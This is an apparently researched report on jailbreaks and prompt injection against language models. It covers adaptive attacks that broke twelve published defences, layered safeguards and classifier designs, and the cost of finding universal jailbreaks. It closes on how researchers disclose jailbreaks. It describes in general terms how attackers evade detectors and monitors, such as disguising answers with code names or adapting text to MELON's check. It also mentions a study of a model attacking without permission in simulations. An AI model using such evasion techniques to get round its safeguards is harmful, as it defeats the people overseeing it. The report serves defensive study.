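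Adversarial training requires a search for the most damaging change to each input. For images, developers can use the gradient to quickly find a change close to the worst one, but for text the search is slow and unreliable, and there is no exact formula for how harmful an answer is. Developers therefore mostly train language models on attacks that have already worked, which may not prepare the models for new ones.

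### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the work was published at USENIX Security 2026, a leading computer security conference.

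The researchers used four kinds of attack and chose the ones most likely to work on each defence:

- **Gradient:** they used Zou and colleagues' suffix search, but only on one defence, because they consider such attacks unreliable on text.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacker model read how the defence worked, made five attempts per session and saw the result of each. Training then strengthened whatever had scored well over 32 sessions.
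- **Search:** one language model rewrote promising earlier attempts and another scored the new ones from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries. The paper's summary calls this random search, though the scores guide it.
- **People:** over 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

The table gives the best automated result that the researchers reported in their main tests.

| Type | Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
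|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with special symbols | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds an optimised instruction against harmful requests | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Diverts the model's internal activity on harmful requests | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
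| Training | MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task to a planted one | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Separate detector | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Separate detector | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Separate detector | 90% |
| Secret | Data Sentinel | Checks that the text doesn't distract a model from repeating a secret word | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
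| Secret | MELON | Runs the agent again with a different task and looks for repeated actions | 95% |

The results for Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and the four filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests differed between defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank them.

Prompt Sandwiching failed because repeating the user's task doesn't help if the planted text is disguised as part of that task. In Nora's example, the software would repeat her request after the rival cook's email. But the rival could claim in the email that the calendar won't accept the fair until somebody has sent the recipe, so the repeated request would give the model another reason to send it.

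MELON would run Nora's agent a second time, instructing it only to summarise the email. If the agent still tried to send the recipe, the instruction to send it must have come from the email. The search got past this defence 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without details of how the defence worked. With those details, it found text that told the model to behave differently when summarising, and succeeded 95% of the time.

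People broke every defence they faced. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 situations that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each situation and the search ran only once. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

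Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion about automation therefore needs some qualification. The same search program used feedback to adapt to many different defences, though people were still better at finding what it missed.

### The limits of these results

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so they gave the attackers plenty of computing power and did not model account bans. The attackers also had useful feedback, since the search received the detectors' confidence scores and the human participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. A criminal who plants text on a web page rarely gets either kind of feedback, but could practise on their own copy of the system.

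The search often didn't need many queries. Its successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence took a median of 13 queries. It usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The attacks' success depended on the model as well as the defence. Without a defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted AgentDojo's standard attack every time, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. With Spotlighting, the search succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 Mini and 99% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues expect that more attempts would raise the figures for GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

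The study also left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. The study's attacks would have been bound to fail against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios. The results are strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to recognise or ignore malicious text, but not against every defence.

### Deciding whether an attack worked

A tester can check whether an image classifier's answer is right, but has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues explain how this can distort a test. If a defence uses the same judge model as the test and blocks every answer that the judge labels harmful, it will get a perfect score, because the test will count any harmful answer that the judge misses as a failed attack.

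A defence can look safe by refusing everything, so the tester has to measure how useful the model still is across an open-ended range of tasks. The owner of a commercial chatbot may also change the model without notice, and other researchers then can't repeat the test.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge some opposing views. One view is that jailbreaks might be easier to defend against than adversarial images, because the owner only has to prevent certain behaviour and doesn't need the right answer to every input. This is less reassuring because forbidden requests aren't easy to tell from harmless ones. Another is that several imperfect safeguards may give enough protection in practice, even without a proof of security.

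Answers are easier to judge for prompt injection, where a program can check, for example, whether an agent sent an email. Even there, Nasr and colleagues found mistakes in their competition's automatic scoring and had people review disputed results. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to advance the science should work on narrow, well-defined problems of this kind.

### A defence from 2026

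In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested their defence against adaptive attackers from the start. They trained a model on pairs of prompts, such as a plain harmful request and a disguised version of it, so that its internal activity on the disguised request would match the original model's activity on the plain one. If the original model would refuse the plain request, the trained model should refuse the disguised one too.

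The training compares activity only at the last few markers before the model starts its reply, typically about six. It minimises

the sum, over all layers and these positions, of (activity on disguised prompt − original activity on plain prompt)².

Shah and colleagues compared this with training the model to reproduce its own answer to the plain prompt. They tested both methods on five open models that write out their reasoning before answering. For the adaptive tests, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded nearly every time against undefended models.

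The results for prompt injection on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, show that without adaptive tests a designer could have chosen the weaker defence. On one set of existing attacks, 29.6% succeeded against the new method and 4.4% against the answer-based one. Under adaptive attack, 37.0% succeeded against the new method and 57.4% against the answer-based one.

The new method cut the adaptive attackers' success at jailbreaking to near zero on three of the five models, though it usually lowered scores on a general knowledge test by a few points. Neither method reliably stopped prompt injection on Gemma-4-E4B-it, a small Google model.

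This is better evidence than most of the earlier defences had, but the designers ran the test themselves and used only one kind of attacker. All five models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the most important part of a defence, which here would be the activity at those few markers. An outsider with the model's files might do better that way than an attacker that learns only from its successes and failures. Skilled people might also do better than that attacker, since they beat every defence in Nasr and colleagues' competition.

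### What a credible test contains

Athalye and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues largely agree on what a designer should do before claiming that a defence works:

- State a claim that others can check, such as 90% accuracy against a white-box attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8 levels.
- Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works and can query it.
- Design new attacks after finishing the defence, and again after every repair.
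- Try several attacks and count an input as safe only if all of them fail. If one attack fools 30 images out of 100 and another fools a different 30, robust accuracy is 40%, not 70%.
- Let skilled people attack the defence, with full details of how it works.
- Check the scoring by hand, and report false positives and any loss of usefulness.
- Release the code or give outsiders another easy way to attack the system.

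Passing all this still doesn't prove that a defence is secure, only that these attackers failed to break it.

### Is a breakable defence still useful?

Athalye and colleagues reject the argument that a defence for image classifiers only has to make attacks take more time or computing power. They say a defence is no more robust because an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Nasr and colleagues likewise don't count a defence as secure if a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors can beat it. They do accept that detectors have practical value, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

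In their tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard raised the median number of queries before a successful attack from 13 to 46, and the search failed completely in 29% of cases. However, the agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. PromptGuard barely affected ordinary tasks, but it raised the median only to 21 queries and stopped only 6% of attacks.

Thirty extra queries are almost no burden if the attacker can make them unobserved, and an attack that works can often be reused. The extra queries matter more if the owner watches for blocked attempts and closes the accounts behind them, because each failure then increases the attacker's risk of losing access. An attacker who practises on a private copy of the defence avoids that risk until the attack is ready.

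## How hard is it to get past the safeguards on today's models?

Owners of the best-defended models now combine several defences rather than relying on a single one such as PIGuard. An attacker has to get past all of them with the same request without losing their account.

### The layers around a flagship model

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes such a combination for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model as of July 2026. Anthropic protects its flagship, Claude Fable 5, similarly. The table shows what each layer would do if the publisher of detective novels used them all on its chatbot.

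| Layer | What happens at the publisher | What the layer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The chatbot declines to name the murderer | Stops plain requests at almost no running cost |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate models block questions or answers that give the murderer away | Catches requests that fooled the chatbot itself |
| Monitoring across requests | Software notices one reader asking about every suspect in turn | Catches attacks that look harmless one message at a time |
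| Account bans | The publisher closes that reader's account | Limits how often an attacker can try |
| Rapid retraining | Staff reproduce a new trick, train the safeguards on it and test again | Shortens the useful life of a jailbreak |
| Wider access for vetted users | Book reviewers who prove their identity may discuss the ending | Lets the publisher be stricter with everyone else |

Any recent progress seems to have come mostly from the layers around the model rather than from better refusal training. When OpenAI attacked its models without those layers, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted about as well as GPT-5.5 and other recent models. OpenAI considers these results provisional.

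Closing attackers' accounts is crude but can greatly reduce their chance of success. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, but only a 5% chance if the owner closes the account after five attempts. Someone who can cheaply open new accounts will get around this limit. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, it wrote that no single safeguard is enough against determined misuse.

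Extra layers help most when they fail on different attacks. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% still do when they miss the same attacks. A disguise that hides a request from one classifier may well hide it from another with similar training, so it helps if the layers use different information.

Owners also search for new attacks themselves. OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100 graphics processor. It continues this search after release.

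### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published detailed measurements of one layer, its safety classifiers. The company writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what its models may discuss. The rules might allow help with chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. A language model generates many examples of allowed and forbidden content, and developers train the classifiers on them. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

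The first version, from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the answer as the model wrote it. The second classifier could stop the answer partway through.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent over 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in a prototype, and none succeeded. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so the researchers made a more lenient, practical version, which those 3,000 hours did not test. Anthropic reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and added 23.7% to computing costs. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking it, participants found one universal jailbreak.

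Further testing exposed two weaknesses, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Some attacks scatter the pieces of a request through a longer text, and others get the model to disguise its answer. In the second kind, for example, a reader of detective novels might ask the chatbot to call each suspect by the name of a flower, so that "It was the tulip" looks harmless to a classifier that checks only the answers.

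Such tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, but it scored 49% under one attack of this kind and 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks concerned the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a third that degrades the answers even less.

They replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. This took 50% more computing, so they added a classifier that uses less computing to screen conversations first and pass only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

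In the final version, the first check is a probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers inside the model as it writes. Developers train the weights to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones. The model has already computed the numbers, so a probe costs almost nothing. On a model with 27 billion parameters, it would take about 377,000 operations per word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month of real use, the probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to a second stage, which combined two scores:

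final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score.

The probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did, so the combination caught more attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four designs to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a serious weakness when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

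| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses | Testers' queries | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

No one found a universal jailbreak for the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Anthropic estimates that the design uses about 1% as much computing power as running the model does.

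The saving in computing is clear, but the last row alone is weak evidence of greater security. At the first design's rate, testers would have expected about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer designs together provide better evidence, with 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries, less than half the first design's rate. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

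Most of the 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, can't be due to the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real requests.

### The safety margin

The owner sets the threshold score above which a classifier blocks a conversation. Lowering it stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. As an invented example, suppose an owner receives a million requests a day, of which 200 are harmful.

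| Block scores above | Attacks missed, out of 200 | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 100 | 58% |
| 70 | 20 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 50 | 6 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 30 | 2 | 50,000 | 0.4% |

Lowering the classifier's threshold from 90 to 70 stops 40 more attacks and blocks 900 more harmless requests. Lowering it from 50 to 30 stops only 4 more attacks and blocks another 40,000 harmless requests. Because harmful requests are rare, a classifier with a low threshold mostly blocks harmless ones.

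Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks as a precaution. When it restored Fable 5 after a suspension, Anthropic said it had set a wider margin for cybersecurity than on earlier models. The classifiers are meant to always block requests to write ransomware. For now, they are also meant to block requests to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), although security professionals write these too. The margin also covers a large share of requests to scan public systems, a low-risk task. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users can retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

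The best threshold depends on how much harm a missed attack could do. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Blocked questions go to Opus 5, a less capable model, so users still get some help. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which reduced switches to Opus 5 by about 85%.

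An owner can reduce false positives by moving the classifier's threshold, but only a better classifier can do so without missing more attacks. Anthropic attributes the change to a classifier that distinguishes harmless questions from risky ones more accurately. It says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but its announcement gives no rate for missed attacks. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% came from greater accuracy and how much from accepting a higher risk of missed attacks.

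Professional researchers gain little from the change, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic has a separate verification programme that gives life scientists looser biology safeguards on some of its other models. Such a programme lets a company keep a strict threshold for the public, but an attacker could try to pose as a scientist or steal a scientist's account.

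### Counting an attacker's effort

An attack success rate doesn't show how much work the attack took. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) describe two models asked to defame a public figure. One complies immediately and the other on the tenth attempt, but a test that allows ten attempts gives both a success rate of 100%. The researchers prefer a measure from older computer security, the work factor, or the effort an attacker needs to break a system.

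Researchers measured the effort needed to jailbreak a model in computing operations. Within ten attempts, a set of ready-made jailbreaks worked on 99% of requests to a very small model and 94% of requests to one 14 times larger. Reaching a 50% success rate took 2.8 times as much computing on the larger model. But the count includes the operations used to run the target model, and a larger model uses more of them even if it is no harder to fool.

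The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures difficulty by how long its experts take to break a model. Its team took ten minutes to break the earlier of the two models that Davies compared and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the later one. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the later model required a new universal jailbreak, and the two attacks worked about equally well. Both attacks sought help with biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, so the 40-fold difference doesn't describe progress in general. A novice would probably need far longer than seven hours.

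UK AISI found at least one universal jailbreak for every system it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so disguising a request doesn't always damage the answer as badly as it did in Cunningham and colleagues' tests.

The institute also found little relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. In data from the 2025 competition with Gray Swan AI, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. This supports Davies's view that safeguards improve mainly through deliberate effort. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent models.

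### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures effort in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. In July 2026 they tested four flagship models with 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

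The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber attacks. Trying every combination on all 72 requests in each domain would have taken too many resources, so the researchers tested in stages. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then on 24 others if it worked on at least half of the eight, and on all 72 only if it worked on at least half of the 24. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

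| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000, if one exists |

The cost depends on the price of each trial and how often trials succeed. If a trial costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p trials on average, so

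average cost = c/p.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly five times as expensive to break as Grok 4.5, mainly because fewer combinations worked. Against Grok, 63 of 1,000 trials succeeded, or about one in 16. At $58 per success, each trial must have cost about $3.65. Against Gemini, about one trial in 56 succeeded, at about $5 per trial.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates what the $58 buys. It describes an attack that works in every domain, but the paper requires success in only one. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models.

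The dollar amounts also depend on how they are calculated. The announcement gives $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5, while a more detailed calculation in the paper gives $206. That calculation assumes the attacker tests a jailbreak on about 100 requests to confirm it is reliable, and it gives less weight to near-duplicate jailbreaks. If this attacker skipped the cheap first test and ran every combination in full, the cost would rise to $954. Grok remained the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest under every setting Timm and colleagues used, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

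When every trial fails, the formula gives only a lower limit on the average cost of a success. By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a success rule out a success rate above 0.3%, at 95% confidence. If each trial cost a hypothetical $40, the average cost of a success would be at least 40/0.003, or about $13,300. It could be far higher, or there could be no successful combination.

Another 1,000 failures would double the limit without the model being any stronger, so the limit partly measures the size of the test. Timm and colleagues' detailed calculation gives the same limit of $14,200 wherever they found no attack that worked, including for Grok 4.5 on biology, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

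The prices cover only the queries, not the attacker's time, the work of building the software or the risk of losing accounts. But the automatic judges missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked, and wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes, so the real number of jailbreaks is probably higher. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were accurate.

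### Why experts still got through

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with its "strongest set" of safeguards, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for this model either. But The Decoder reports that UK AISI developed one in six hours. It worked on all the malicious cyber requests in the test, including those where the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, and UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

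The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbroken model seemed to perform as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill. OpenAI reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them, but UK AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones.

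These findings are compatible with FAR.AI's because the tests differed. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Even their expert wrote all 500 combinations in advance, whereas a red-teamer who spends hours on one system can learn from each refusal. Timm's team also tested only chat answers, while UK AISI's jailbreaks worked on long tasks with tools. Timing probably mattered too, since FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had responded to the attacks UK AISI found before launch.

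Six hours of an expert's time at a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour would cost $1,200, far less than $14,000. FAR.AI's limit applies to an attacker who combines known techniques at random. The best safeguards seem to stop that attacker, but they only delay a skilled specialist.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This strengthens the case for monitoring across requests, because a long series of attempts may be easier to recognise than any single one.

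All these figures are for models released by July 2026. UK AISI published a study of OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra in September, but it examined attacks that the model carried out without permission in simulations, not how hard the model is to jailbreak. FAR.AI plans to test new flagship models as they appear.

### Models that anyone can download

All the models in FAR.AI's comparison run on their owners' computers. When an owner publishes a model's weights instead, most of the safeguards no longer work. People who download the model can turn off its classifiers, and the owner can't see their requests or cut off their access. The owner can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it. Refusal training remains in the weights, but UK AISI notes that basic techniques remove it cheaply. Panfilov and colleagues removed it from 22 open models.

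FAR.AI relied on this weakness to build its own test. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which anyone can download, to draft harmful requests and write sample answers for the judges. They also had open models rate the requests, because commercial models often refused to.

An owner can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open model by removing certain material from its training data. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can work without harming useful abilities, but it is unclear how precise or effective the method can be in practice.

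An attacker who can't break Fable 5 can turn to a weaker open model. UK AISI cites outside estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap lasts, safeguards on closed models can delay most attackers' access to a dangerous new ability by several months. Defenders can use that time to prepare, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can use an unguarded model to exploit them.

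## How do researchers report a weakness, and how is its severity rated?

Rapid retraining, one of the defenses around today's flagship models, works only on jailbreaks the owner knows about. People outside the company find many of them, and they can tell the owner, post the technique online or sell it. The software industry, which has faced the same problem for decades, uses coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the owner first, allows an agreed time for a fix and then publishes.

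### Coordinated disclosure in software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which issued the 2019 notice about Cylance's antivirus products, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (Carnegie Mellon University) and *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describe its role. Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially made file can take over a popular program for opening compressed files.

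1. The researcher sends a report to CERT/CC through its online system, VINCE.
2. Analysts review the report and find that several other companies have copied the same faulty code into their products.
3. CERT/CC tells all these companies privately and arranges an embargo, a period of usually a few months in which nobody publishes the flaw.
4. The companies write fixes and release them.
5. CERT/CC publishes a note about the flaw, with an identifying number so that everyone can tell which flaw it means. The researcher can now publish too.

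The embargo gives the companies time to protect their users. Its end date also puts pressure on them, because the flaw will then become public whether or not they have fixed it.

Some weaknesses in AI products fit this process well. EchoLeak, for example, affected only a Microsoft product, and the company fixed it before the details became public.

### Why jailbreaks fit less well

A jailbreak often works on other companies' models too, and still more companies may have built products on those models, so one report may concern many organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a researcher could spend a day or more filling in forms to tell a dozen organisations.

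It is also harder to say when an owner has fixed a jailbreak. A programmer can remove a software flaw by correcting the code, but a model's owner can usually only make a technique less likely to work. According to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, after researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation confirmed the figure. An attacker may still find a variation that works, so an embargo that lasts until the problem is completely solved might never end.

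Proof of a weakness may also be dangerous. A researcher who has found a way to take over a computer can prove it harmlessly, for example by making the computer open its calculator, but one who claims that a chatbot will explain how to build a chemical weapon may have to show the explanation. If the weakness is that a model will generate sexual images of children, even possessing the proof can be a crime.

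### Where researchers can send a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, compared the reporting channels in August 2026. The table combines their findings with Anthropic's published terms.

| Owner | Where a report can go | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | An open programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws | Anyone can submit, without payment or a confidentiality agreement |
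| Anthropic, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | A bounty programme, by application | Participants may not discuss even a fixed jailbreak without permission |
| OpenAI, the same four subjects | A bounty programme, by application | Confidentiality covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback forms inside its products | The programme for security flaws excludes jailbreaks |
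| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | A general safety email address | The bounty programme excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | No dedicated channel listed | The programme for security flaws excludes jailbreaks |

A bounty programme pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic sets the payment using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's forbidden answers are. Companies can also offer bounties before they release a system. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic invited researchers to look for universal jailbreaks in classifiers it had not yet deployed publicly.

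Anthropic's open cyber programme is much closer to coordinated disclosure. Researchers can publish after agreeing the timing with the company, and can report the same jailbreak to other model owners. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government restricted access to Fable 5 over a reported cyber jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure, more than the size of the risk, explains why cyber jailbreaks have an open channel and biological ones don't.

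They also write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak about weapons of mass destruction. This is slightly too strong for Anthropic, whose May 2026 policy for ordinary security flaws excludes jailbreaks from the bounty but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic makes no specific promise about how it will handle those emails. But someone who reports a flaw in Anthropic's login system can expect an acknowledgement within three business days, and Anthropic promises never to stop them reporting similar flaws to other companies. Even these researchers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before they publish, and Anthropic sets itself no deadline for giving it.

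### Passing a report to other companies

Owners can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum announced an agreement to share information in March 2025 and a progress update in February 2026, according to its *Publications*. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a committee of the US Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* that the arrangement was the first of its kind.

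Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use it. Without those figures, a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company can't tell whether the others will learn of it. SpaceXAI is not a member, although its Grok 4.5 was one of the two models broken for under $300 in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

Academic researchers and their partners released FLARE-AI in July 2026. It lets someone who finds a flaw report it to many recipients with one form. Its developers reviewed 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including Anthropic and Google. The developers wanted to connect the existing channels rather than add a competing one (*FLARE-AI*, 2026).

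The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the questions that apply. The software uses the answers to suggest which companies, coordinators and public databases should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. At the start, the reporter is asked whether the report involves sexual images of children. If it does, the software refers the reporter to the authorities and doesn't accept the material.

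CERT/CC is one of the recipients, and its staff can check whether other companies' products have the same weakness and arrange disclosure with all the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon, who advised the project, points out that someone who spots a problem in one model usually isn't looking at other models.

FLARE-AI can't yet do most of what its developers intend. At its launch it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations, and researchers had to download their reports and send them to the others themselves. A single form will save researchers time, but it can't make a company fix anything, and a company that ignores emails about jailbreaks may ignore these reports too.

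### The dispute over confidentiality

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including a redacted one with step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Gleave's organisation tests models for several owners and has contacts at others, so they usually listen to its reports. But the owners dispute how serious its findings are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

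Researchers' main complaint about the bounty programmes is that the confidentiality agreements have no end date. A researcher who signs one may never be able to tell a government about a jailbreak, or warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Those who refuse to sign have little alternative to posting the jailbreak on social media, and many do. When OpenAI offered a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News objected that participants would have no recourse if the company rejected their findings.

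Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that the companies have a good reason for some secrecy. A jailbreak that becomes public before the owner has fixed it could help someone cause serious harm. But a temporary embargo also prevents this, so the risk doesn't justify keeping a jailbreak secret after the fix, except for the prompts and answers that would still be dangerous.

Google gives a different reason for excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme. It says that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which makes the programme unsuited to them, and it relies instead on the feedback forms in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let an owner block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also tried Google's forms. One let them mark an answer as unsafe but not explain the technique behind it, and they got no acknowledgement.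 The other was for content illegal in the user's country, and came with a warning that Google might take no action.

Google is probably right that no quick fix will end jailbreaks, but that is a weak argument against accepting detailed reports. An owner who knows about a jailbreak technique can watch for it and close the accounts of people using it, even when a lasting fix is months away.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits is another motive. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company may avoid recording a risk because the record could later help someone prove negligence. This might explain some of the silence, but so might a small safety team with more messages than it can answer, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence of motive.

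They ask owners to make these changes now:

- limit confidentiality to harmful answers and full prompts, with exceptions for governments and other affected companies,
- publish the criteria for rating a jailbreak as severe, and let an independent expert hear appeals,
- keep reporting programmes open all year, for all the most dangerous subjects,
- share data on jailbreaks and fixes with other owners regularly.

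They would eventually like an independent body to receive the reports, rate them, notify every affected owner at once and pay rewards from a fund that the owners contribute to. The body would also publish how long each owner took to fix its models. Gleave's organisation might gain work from such a system, but the proposal closely follows what CERT/CC already does for software.

### Legal protection for testers

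A researcher who tests a chatbot's safeguards usually has to ask it for things the owner's terms of use forbid. The owner could then close the researcher's account or take legal action. Some companies therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow stated rules.

AI researchers proposed such protection for their own field in 2024. Zhu and colleagues trace FLARE-AI to that proposal and to the argument that coordinated disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* followed in 2025, with 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise its demands in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: protection for researchers, better reporting and a way to coordinate the response. In return, researchers would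 have duties such as not harming real users and giving the owner a chance to fix a flaw before publication.

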